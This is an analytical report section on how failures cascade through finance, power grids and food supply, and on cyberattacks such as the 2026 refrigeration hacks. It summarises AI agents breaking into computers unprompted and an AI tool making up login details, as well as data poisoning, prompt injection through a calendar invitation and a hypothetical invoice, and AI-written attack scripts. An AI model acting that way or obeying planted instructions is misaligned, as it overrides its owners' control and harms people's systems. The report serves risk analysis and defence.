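In the simplest model of a cascade, each failure causes r further failures on average. The first failure causes r more, those cause r × r, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

The expected total is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit, though a real cascade stops when there is nothing left to fail. Small changes in r matter most when r is high. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, from 10 to 5, but cutting r from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

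AI can raise r by reacting faster than people can check it, or by reacting automatically to a signal from another automatic system. It can also raise r by making thin stocks look safe. If better forecasts let a depot hold one day's milk instead of three, a two-day stoppage at the dairy will empty shops that the larger stock would have kept supplied. AI lowers r when it detects a fault early or finds another route for the goods. A routing program can lower r by sending goods around a failed depot, but it may raise r if every company's software picks the same alternative depot and overloads it.

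AI that reduces the number of first failures can still increase harm if it makes failures spread more. Suppose a sector has ten first failures a year and each failure directly causes an average of 0.5 more (r = 0.5). The expected total is 20 failures a year. If AI halves the number of first failures but raises r to 0.9, the expected total rises to 50.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Finance has the best evidence on fast cascades because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

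A joint report by two American regulators, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), traces the fall to one large sale. A fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index. The program was not AI but followed a fixed rule, which was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High volume normally means many buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading firms were passing contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding lasting demand. The program therefore sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes.

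*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of one of the two regulators, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading. The exchange disputed the importance of the sale, which made up less than 9 percent of volume while it lasted. American authorities later charged a British trader over fake orders that they said had added to the selling pressure. The feedback between the programs, which is what matters for cascades, is less disputed.

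A failure at Knight Capital, a large American share trader, was just as fast but spread much less. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and a signal meant for that software activated old code on the eighth. The old code kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it after buying or selling enough no longer worked. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made the old code run there too. Knight needed a rescue from investors and some share prices swung wildly, but the cascade ratio was high only within the company, because other firms kept trading.

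Both cases are older than today's AI models, and regulators' concerns about AI trading are still mostly theoretical. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to hold similar investments and sell them at the same time in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked much of the data they needed. In a survey of British financial firms that the Bank and another regulator published in 2024, only 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

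### Grain futures, automatic orders and export bans

A flash crash in wheat futures would probably have little effect on the bread supply, because mills hold stocks and ships take weeks to deliver grain. A lasting price movement is more dangerous. Companies that buy and store grain usually sell futures to protect themselves against falling prices, and when prices rise they have to deposit cash with the exchange. In spring 2008, these deposits became so large that some American grain companies stopped offering farmers contracts for later delivery. The shock spread from the market to farms, but it took weeks, which gave companies time to borrow money or change their terms.

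Automatic ordering is more like the selling program of 2010, because each company may treat another's order as evidence of what customers want. Say a shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day and keeps three days' stock. Sales rise to 110, so its software orders 110 cartons to replace those sold and 30 more to raise its stock to the new three-day level. The depot's orders from the shop have jumped from 100 to 140, and its software forecasts that they will stay there. If the depot also keeps three days' stock, it orders 260 cartons from the dairy: 140 to replace those sent to the shop and 120 to raise its own stock. The next day the shop orders only 110, so the depot has too much milk and orders just 20. A 10 percent rise in sales has made orders to the dairy go from 100 to 260 to 20.

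Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect and knew of it long before companies used AI. More sophisticated software could reduce it. A depot that could see the shop's sales would order 170 cartons on the first day instead of 260. But a model trained on past orders can learn to forecast the same swings, and if it sends orders automatically, people may not notice the error until a lorry arrives with too much or too little milk.

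Export restrictions can also cascade. One country's ban raises the world price, which gives other governments a reason to protect their own consumers. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that export restrictions and cuts in import duties together caused about 45 percent of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices. Here r depends on governments, which usually take days or weeks to decide and so have time to consult each other. AI could shorten that time if officials in several countries relied on similar price alarms, but there is no documented case of this.

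### Data centres that leave the grid together

Power grids have recently had fast failures involving the AI industry as an electricity customer, although AI was not controlling the grid. Data centres are very sensitive to voltage changes and switch to batteries or diesel generators when the grid is disturbed. This protects the computers but suddenly leaves the grid with more power than it needs, so its voltage and frequency rise.

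On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line automatically switched back on several times to test whether the fault had cleared, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. About 1,260 MW of this dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand.

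No single site was large enough to cause the problem. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 data-centre connections that each dropped between 2 and 85 MW of load. The event was mainly a common-mode failure, because many customers followed a similar rule in response to the same voltage dips. Operators restored normal voltage, and the event did no serious harm.

In February 2025 about 1,500 MW left the same part of the grid in a similar event. A larger event on 22 July 2026 did include a cascade. A line failed in northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. PJM, which operates the grid there and in a dozen other states, reports that this raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave. The second wave was 37 percent as large as the first. At the same ratio, a third wave would have been about 400 MW, but none followed. Automatic switches had disconnected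 some of the equipment that raises voltage, and operators disconnected more. The preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) show that the customers reconnected within 30 minutes.

The true cascade ratio may have been lower. In that preliminary timeline, the second wave came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to switch the line back on, so another voltage dip may have caused part of it. Data centres also host ordinary websites and business software, and the published accounts don't show how many of the computers were running AI.

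Rising voltage can cascade into a blackout. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected as the voltage rose, which pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect. Both countries' mainland grids collapsed within minutes. Data centres are not known to have caused that blackout, but it shows why operators worry about sudden jumps in voltage. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that large customers can cut their demand within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", which is an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling.

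Grid companies also had little idea how these customers would behave. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC looked at about 33,000 MW of data-centre demand and found that grid models couldn't predict how 77 percent of it would respond to a disturbance. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert with seven recommended actions, including better models and tests before a data centre connects. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) makes clear that companies would face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

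POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that the federal energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until the end of 2026 to submit mandatory reliability standards. FERC issued the order on 16 July, six days before the 2026 event in Virginia. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more. The first set won't specify how large a disturbance a data centre must withstand without disconnecting from the grid, but NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027.

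In the meantime, PJM has proposed its own limits and sent them to FERC in November 2026. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes a version in which a data centre could use less power during a deep voltage dip but would have to return to more than 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. This would lower r directly, because the first wave of departures would be too short to raise the voltage for long. Older sites may remain a problem. A similar rule in Texas exempts many data centres that were already running or had signed connection agreements by November 2025.

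### From a power failure to an empty shop

A long regional blackout could reach food shops through water, cold storage and payments, but something delays the failure at each link.

Water utilities need electricity to treat and pump water. During a power outage, water towers and diesel generators can keep the taps running for a time, and utilities can ration supplies or cut off less urgent users. Some towns would keep their water throughout the outage because it flows downhill from a reservoir.

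Many large cold stores get rid of heat by evaporating water, so a store with its own generator may still have to stop cooling if the mains water supply fails. A water tank on site or a delivery by tanker can prevent this. If the cooling stops, a full freezer warehouse with its doors shut may stay cold enough for days, but fresh milk and meat spoil much sooner.

Shops and wholesalers trying to sell the food that survives may lose the ability to take card payments within hours, as the batteries in phone masts run down. Some card terminals can store payments and send them later, customers can use cash, and wholesalers can give regular customers credit. A shop without working tills may still sell tins and bread by recording sales on paper. Lorries from outside the region can replace some of the spoiled food if the roads are open and drivers can get fuel.

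All these links fail only if the blackout lasts longer than each delay. In Spain, many shops closed or took only cash, but the power was back by the next morning, before food supplies ran low.

The delays aren't independent, though, because the backup at nearly every link is a diesel generator. A region with 400 generators that each need fuel every two days would need 200 deliveries a day. If the local tankers could make only 120, about 80 generators would run dry on the first day that refuelling was due, including some at pumping stations and cold stores. Each operator's fuel contract may look adequate because its planners assumed that other operators would not need the same tankers.

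AI could increase or reduce the harm from a cascade. A cold store whose staff can't run the cooling without its software might lose food even while the building has power and water. An AI system that ranked the 400 generators by the harm a stoppage would cause could help the same 120 deliveries save more food and lives. Neither possibility has been tested in any known blackout.

### Do most cascades die out?

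Most cascades stop early, which is the strongest evidence against them as a route to catastrophe. Power lines fail often, and customers rarely notice. Ian Dobson's 2012 study of line failures at an American utility found that most first failures led to no others, but that the chance of further failures grew as a cascade went on, probably because each lost line puts more strain on the rest. A single value of r measured from common, small cascades would therefore underestimate how far a large one could spread.

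Even with a constant r, the model produces many small cascades and a few very large ones. If r is 0.9 and the number of further failures varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), more than half of cascades stop after one or two failures, but about one in 60 exceeds 100 failures. At r = 0.5, cascades of that size practically never occur. An operator who had seen 20 small cascades would have little basis for judging whether the next could be fifty times larger.

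Records of real blackouts show a similar pattern. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) examined 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. The average one affected about 254,000 customers and the largest 7.5 million, about 30 times as many. Above roughly 230,000 customers, the sizes fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Blackouts ten times as large were about 20 times as rare, so together they would affect about half as many customers as the smaller ones. But if neighbouring areas had no help to send, and a blackout ten times as large therefore did 30 times as much harm, the larger blackouts would do more harm in total.

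This estimate relies on about 60 large blackouts, and other heavy-tailed curves fit them about as well. The curve also can't extend to blackouts of unlimited size, because grids are finite. The blackout record does not cover failures that spread between sectors, and there is no comparable data for food supply or AI systems.

In August 2003, the year after those records end, a cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software bug had stopped the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators did not realise for over an hour that the network was in trouble. Once the failures spread beyond Ohio, most of the collapse took less than ten minutes. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, which is above California's threshold of 50 but about 100,000 times smaller than the threshold of ten million. Most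 customers had power again within two days because the cascade had disconnected most of the equipment without destroying it.

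## Deliberate attacks on and with AI

Attackers can choose when and where to strike. They can target the backup as well as the main system, wait for a heatwave or the harvest, and attack again after the repair. Records of past accidental faults are therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attack could do.

News reports about AI and sabotage often mix three kinds of attack, for which the evidence is very different.

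| Kind of attack | Example in food | Best evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against ordinary computers | AI-written code probes a dairy's controllers | US agencies reported such code in August 2026, mainly in scouting and testing |
| Attackers target an AI system | False soil readings make an irrigation model flood a field | Demonstrations by researchers, but no well-documented case on a farm |
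| Attackers target ordinary controllers, with no proven use of AI | Freezers heat up overnight | About 700 French sites in October 2026 |

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

A commercial freezer's controller regularly defrosts it by briefly warming the cooling coils. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers broke into refrigeration controllers across France and set the defrost temperatures very high. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by the French cyber and intelligence agencies, puts the number of sites at about 700. Shops lost large amounts of food, and fires started in at least 15 cases. Most of the sites belonged to big retail groups, including Carrefour, Leclerc, Intermarché and Casino, but the attack also hit several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories. The agencies linked it to a simultaneous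 attack on small hydroelectric plants, which had moderate effects.

There is no official figure for the losses. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports one supermarket owner's estimate that they could reach tens of millions of euros nationwide. That is plausible, since a Belgian butcher whose shop was hit in November lost about €15,000 of meat. The same loss at 700 sites would total €10.5 million, and a supermarket holds far more chilled food than a butcher. Losses would have had to average about $1.4 million a site to reach the $1 billion in property damage that California's law requires. The attack is not known to have killed anyone. France has roughly 8,000 supermarkets and hypermarkets, so most shoppers could still buy chilled food nearby.

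The second wave, on 2 November, was smaller and affected more than 100 establishments. The Korea Times' *Caught cold* lists shops in Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* later put the total at at least 11 countries. Carrefour Belgium confirmed problems at 15 stores, according to Outlook India. Attackers set freezers in Sweden and Estonia to 50°C. The danger also extended beyond food, as staff at a blood bank in France had to move some of their stock to other cold stores.

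These attacks disabled the equipment and also cut the time staff had to respond. A freezer that loses power stays cold long enough for staff to find the fault or move the stock, but one that heats its contents gives them much less time. The Belgian butcher lost the meat despite being woken at 3.30 in the morning.

The attacks also caused a common-mode failure, because competing chains had bought the same equipment. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that many of the affected units in both waves ran on controllers from the Danish company Danfoss. The French alert in October also named equipment from a second maker, Copeland.

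### France's accusation and Iran's denial

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR gives four reasons. The attackers worked through computers that were also used in the same period to scout industrial equipment, with techniques the unit was known for. They searched for targets with a tool the unit habitually uses. An online outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' computers.

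The shared computers are the strongest of these clues, since another group could copy the techniques, plant some Farsi or let the outlet take the credit. The agencies call the evidence a body of indications, and Reuters could not establish exactly how they had reached their conclusion. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor has asked for international arrest warrants.

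Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless". IBTimes UK's *'Unable To Manage Fridges'* notes that the Iranian statements did not address the French evidence. It adds that the European Commission acknowledged the French finding but did not independently confirm it, and that no authority has shown that one group carried out all the November attacks. There are other suspects, since the security firm Forescout has counted more than 20 confirmed attacks on refrigeration systems in 2026, many linked to pro-Russian groups.

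### Did AI play a part?

Investigators have not said that AI played any part in either wave, and CERT-FR's report on the French attack doesn't mention AI. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, blamed "basic security shortcomings", meaning refrigeration systems that were open to the internet and had weak passwords. Danfoss said most of the French systems that failed were older models for which it no longer provides security updates.

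The number of sites doesn't show that AI was involved either. An ordinary program can repeat the same action at hundreds of sites, and CERT-FR reports that since at least June 2024 Shahid Kaveh has had software that can find and operate three makes of industrial equipment. The attackers may still have used a chatbot to read a manual or write code, and investigators might never be able to tell.

The best-known earlier attack on the food industry also had no known AI component. In May 2021 a criminal group used ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, against JBS, the world's largest meat company. JBS stopped work at all its American beef plants, which handle about a fifth of the country's cattle. It paid $11 million and had almost all its plants running normally within about four days. Losing a fifth of production for three days cuts a year's beef output by less than 0.2 percent,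 and the company could make up some of that with extra shifts.

The JBS attack stopped production, but the cattle could wait on the farms and the meat already in cold storage stayed cold. The French attackers destroyed stock while the factories kept producing, so lorries could refill the shelves once the freezers worked again. An attack that both stopped production and spoiled the stock would be much harder to withstand.

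### Water utilities and the warning of August 2026

Minnesota reported at least 30 cyber incidents at water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026, and other states soon reported more. Intruders changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes the disruption as limited. It also covers a Telegraph report that hackers backed by Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, with no effect on the country's wider electricity supply.

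The American government had not formally blamed anyone for the water incidents by November. Many security experts suspected Iran, but Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports that President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota instead. Shahid Kaveh has a history with such equipment. In late 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAveng3rs, a name that France and the United States link to the Revolutionary Guards, broke into controllers at American water facilities. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* notes that many of those controllers still had their default passwords.

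The clearest official evidence that attackers use AI against industrial equipment is a 19 August press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026). It warns of "targeted reconnaissance and capability development" against Siemens controllers in the United States, aided by AI-generated attack scripts. Food and agriculture were among the sectors at risk. In the full advisory, the NSA and four other agencies called this "an active threat" and not "a theoretical risk".

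The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly scouting, development and testing, without confirmed destructive attacks. Some headlines went further and described AI malware hitting American infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. The warning is good evidence that attackers are using AI to prepare, but it doesn't show that AI caused the July water incidents or whether the attackers could have written the same code themselves. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as saying that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

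### What AI models can do in tests

Tests can show whether a model can carry out an attack not yet seen in the real world. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. One imitates a company's office network and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert more than a working day. Another imitates an industrial control system and requires seven steps.

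AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the office range rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the industrial range, the best models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole office attack in three of ten attempts but had failed on the industrial range. In May it reported that a newer version had completed the industrial range too, in three of ten attempts.

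These ranges are easier than real networks in one important way, because nobody is defending them and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. A real intruder with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. If the first failure leads the operator to disconnect the network, the chance stays at 30 percent. How dangerous such a model is to a dairy or a water utility depends heavily on whether anyone is watching the alarms.

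*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a set goal. The study tested only planning and included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete plan.

| Models tested | Share of complete attack plans that succeeded |
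|---|---|
| Top three | About 90 percent |
| Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. The company that made it can't monitor how people use it or block an attacker's account, so the 36.2 percent may matter as much for security as the 90 percent.

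The models in the study never had to make their plans work on real equipment, so the scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed. For example, if a plan is sound 90 percent of the time, but the attacker must then get past four obstacles in the plant, each with a 50 percent chance, the overall chance of success is about 6 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the scores. It also sells security to industrial companies, which gives it an interest in alarming results. On the other hand, its chief technology officer said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

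In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although the AI sometimes made up login details. These figures come mainly from Anthropic, which was assessing the misuse of its own product.

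### Attacks on AI systems

An attacker can also mislead the AI that farmers or operators rely on, without touching the controllers. One way is to poison the training data, which means planting false examples in it. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden flaw. The same number worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

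That result was surprising because many people had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the data. The assumption holds for simpler models. If a program estimates fertiliser needs by averaging a million farm records, 250 records that are each wrong by 100 kilograms per hectare shift the average by only 0.025 kilograms. But a language model can learn a rare pattern separately and show it only when a particular phrase appears, so ordinary tests may miss it. The experiment only made models produce gibberish, however, so it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a large commercial chatbot give convincing but harmful farming advice.

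False sensor readings can mislead a model even if it was trained on good data. An irrigation program that receives false readings of dry soil will water a field that is already wet. False readings can also hide an attack. Food & Drink Business reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security firm Claroty had found flaws in refrigeration controllers from Danfoss and Copeland that would have let an attacker tamper with the cooling while the system still reported normal temperatures. Both companies released fixes, and nobody has established that the October attackers used these flaws. An AI system that watches for faulty freezers would not help against such tampering if it relied on the same readings, but a cheap thermometer with its own alarm would, as long as it didn't send its data through the same controller.

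The newest method is to plant instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives its owner's commands and other people's text in the same form and can confuse the two. In 2025 Israeli researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation and got Google's Gemini assistant to open the shutters and turn on the boiler in a flat. Google said it had since added protections. In the food industry, a supplier's invoice could carry hidden text that tells a supermarket's ordering agent to buy ten times as much milk. The damage would depend on whether the agent can place the order without a person's approval. AI agents have also broken into computers without being told to, but that is a failure to control the agent rather than an attack on it.

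There is no well-documented case of any of these attacks on a farm. One likely reason is that attackers have easier options, such as getting direct access to equipment through a controller with a default password. Data poisoning takes patience and may not work, but it could become more attractive as farms secure their controllers and let AI make more decisions.

### What a $100 billion attack on a power grid would take

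As discussed earlier, a long power failure seems a more direct route to a large food loss than bad farm advice, so it matters what an attacker would have to do to cause one. A loss of $100 billion is a useful benchmark because the Texas crisis of 2021 cost about that much.

The United States produces about $240 of goods and services per person per day. If a blackout stopped all of this production and none of it was made up later, losses would reach $100 billion in the following times.

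| People without power | Loss per day | Days needed to lose $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2.4 billion | 42 |
| 50 million | $12 billion | 8 |
| 93 million | $22 billion | 4.5 |

The method is crude, but it gives a reasonable estimate for the blackout of August 2003. At that year's output per person, 50 million people would have lost about $5.5 billion a day, and most had power again within two days. Estimates of the American loss usually range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

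The number of people in the last row comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London. In it, attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and the economy loses $243 billion over several years. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

Real attacks on power grids have done much less. Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and staff restored power within six hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. On 29 December 2025 attackers hit 30 renewable energy sites and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland, but there was no blackout. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds to the list of targets a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people.

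The weakest assumption in any $100 billion estimate is usually the length of the outage. Some states can switch off part of a grid for a few hours. Keeping tens of millions of people without power for a week probably requires breaking equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which can take two years or more to deliver. Even then, operators can often reroute power. Losses also depend heavily on the weather. Texas lost as much as it did partly because its outage came in freezing weather, when pipes burst in unheated buildings.

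AI's contribution is even harder to estimate. Suppose ten groups in the world could carry out such an attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The expected loss is then about $1 billion a year. If AI doubled the number of groups, it would be $2 billion, assuming the new groups were as likely to attack as the first ten. A state that already has the skill may hold back for fear of retaliation, whereas a small extremist group may not. But a criminal gang would have little to gain, because it can extort a company like JBS without blacking out half a country. These numbers are invented, and no recorded attack is similar enough to provide measured ones.

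### Diseases of crops and livestock

AI could also help someone deliberately spread a plant or animal disease, mainly by making specialist knowledge easier to find. No such attack is known, and the practical work would remain difficult even with that knowledge. Natural outbreaks suggest the possible scale. Foot-and-mouth disease led Britain to kill more than six million animals in 2001 and cost about £8 billion, and African swine fever reduced China's pig herd by about 40 percent in 2018 and 2019. Neither caused a famine, because people could eat other food. A disease that struck a staple grain in several exporting countries would be more dangerous, especially if most of the crop shared a weakness, as American maize did in 1970. Biology tests for AI models mostly cover human diseases, so they provide little evidence on this risk. AI can also help vets and plant inspectors spot outbreaks sooner.

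### Does AI favour attackers?

The argument that AI makes industrial equipment easier to attack is that the equipment used to be protected by its obscurity. Hackers who wanted to attack a particular controller once had to buy one or work through its manuals, according to an expert quoted in Sabin's article on utilities. Many small operators were safe mainly because few people knew how their machines worked. An AI model that can explain the machine and write the code removes much of that protection for every make of controller at once.

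The main objection is that basic weaknesses explain most incidents. The French freezers and the American water controllers of 2023 were exposed to the internet and had poor passwords, so an intruder didn't need AI to get in. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote in its latest yearly review that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". That review is out of date in one respect, because it covers a year when no model had completed AISI's industrial range.

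The two positions can be reconciled. Weak passwords explain why attacks succeed but not how many people attempt them, since the passwords were weak for years without a wave of ruined food. Suppose 5,000 controllers are open to the internet and 20 groups know how to misuse them. If AI raises the number of groups to 200, incidents could increase tenfold without any single attack becoming more sophisticated. Disconnecting 4,500 of the controllers would remove nine-tenths of the targets and might cancel the increase. Both views therefore support disconnecting exposed controllers first, and they differ mainly on how urgent this is.

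That step was slow even after a public warning. The French alert went out on 12 October, three weeks before the second wave. Forescout told Bloomberg that nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems were still exposed in the week before 2 November. Another firm, Rapid7, counted nearly 1,000 after that wave became public. The firms may have counted differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but many retailers had clearly acted and some had not.

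Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in a product before criminals do, help the maker write a fix, and check network records for signs of a break-in. This works best for software that updates itself. If a phone company can send out a fix in a week, finding flaws faster makes its customers safer. But a freezer controller may stay in use for years after its last update, and any flaw discovered during that time helps only attackers. Operators also can't let a defensive AI system probe a treatment plant as freely as an office network, because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment.

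Staffing widens the gap between large and small operators. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* describes a typical water utility as having one IT person who handles everything from email to the controllers that run the plant. Such a utility may gain the most from an AI assistant that explains alerts in plain words, but it is also the least able to check whether the explanations are right.

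The measures that American agencies recommended for refrigeration systems on 5 November do not require AI. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* lists them: take the controls off the public internet, change default passwords, separate the equipment from the office network, replace units that no longer get updates and set limits on safe temperatures. They cost least where a technician can visit in person. A chain with hundreds of shops relies on remote maintenance, so it needs to replace its open connection with a secure one. Some owners may decide that replacing their controllers would cost more than an attack. That may be right for a butcher who stands to lose €15,000 of meat, but it is less likely to be right for a country, because an attacker who can reach one such butcher can often reach hundreds of others on the same night.

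## Authority: what AI systems are allowed to do without a person

An AI system that goes wrong can directly harm only what it is able to change, but a small change can be enough. The attackers who ruined food across France needed to change only one setting on each freezer.

A system's authority is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval. Its capability is how well it performs a task, and it can have a lot of one without much of the other. Suppose a crude irrigation model misreads a sensor and leaves a valve open for ten hours. At 100 cubic metres an hour, that would put 10 centimetres of water on a one-hectare field. A far more capable model that only writes a weekly report on soil moisture can't flood the field unless someone acts on the report. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that limited AI systems can be hard to control if companies deploy them widely or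 connect them to important decisions.

Authority also differs from dependence. A grid company may be unable to plan the next day without a demand forecast, even if the forecasting system is not allowed to take any action itself. An automatic garden sprinkler can water a lawn without anyone's approval, but nobody depends on it.

### A ladder of authority

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Five levels are enough for this report.

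| Level | What the system may do | Example on an irrigated farm |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Report measurements or estimates | It shows that the soil is dry |
| Recommend | Propose an action | It suggests six hours of watering |
| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person agrees | It asks the farmer to tap "yes" |
| Act unless stopped | Announce an action and go ahead if nobody objects | It will water at 4 a.m. unless the farmer cancels |
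| Act alone | Act first and perhaps report later | It waters whenever it calculates that the soil is dry |

Strictly, only the last two levels give the system authority, because a person still has to agree at the third. In practice, a system that acts unless stopped is acting alone if the farmer is asleep or has no phone signal.

Many irrigation controllers already act alone, within limits set by the pump and the pipes. A supplier's platform that can send commands to 10,000 such controllers has far more authority than any one of them. The grid assistant that Thapa and colleagues describe is at the second level, since it recommends switching actions and an operator carries them out. A cloud-operations agent, which maintains the computers behind online services, may officially be at the third level but operate at the fifth if an engineer tells it to fix a problem and stops watching.

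Some AI use has no official level of authority. Thapa and colleagues call tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge "shadow AI". An engineer who pastes a chatbot's code into a pump controller has let the chatbot affect the pump, although the utility has no record of AI there.

The danger of letting an AI system act without a person depends on which actions it may take alone and how easily someone can undo them. More authority isn't always more dangerous, because some actions can't wait for approval. A circuit breaker has to disconnect a faulty line before anyone could respond, and an orchard's frost sprinklers may have to start at three in the morning.

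### Why approval by a person can fail

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the evidence to see that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this by having 27 radiologists each read 50 breast X-rays and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

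Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists chose incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

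Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and no patient's treatment was at stake. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. This high error rate may make the result too optimistic, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

Suppose a cloud agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so it proposes a harmful action every five days on average. If its operators caught errors at the same rate as the inexperienced radiologists, they would approve a harmful action about every six days. At the very experienced radiologists' rate, they would approve one about every nine days. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to cloud operators, but approval gives little protection if the person catches only a minority of the errors.

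Operators may also face too many alarms to judge any of them properly. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. AI played no part in that accident. Software that ranks alarms by importance could help in such a case, but an AI agent that keeps asking for approval makes the problem worse.

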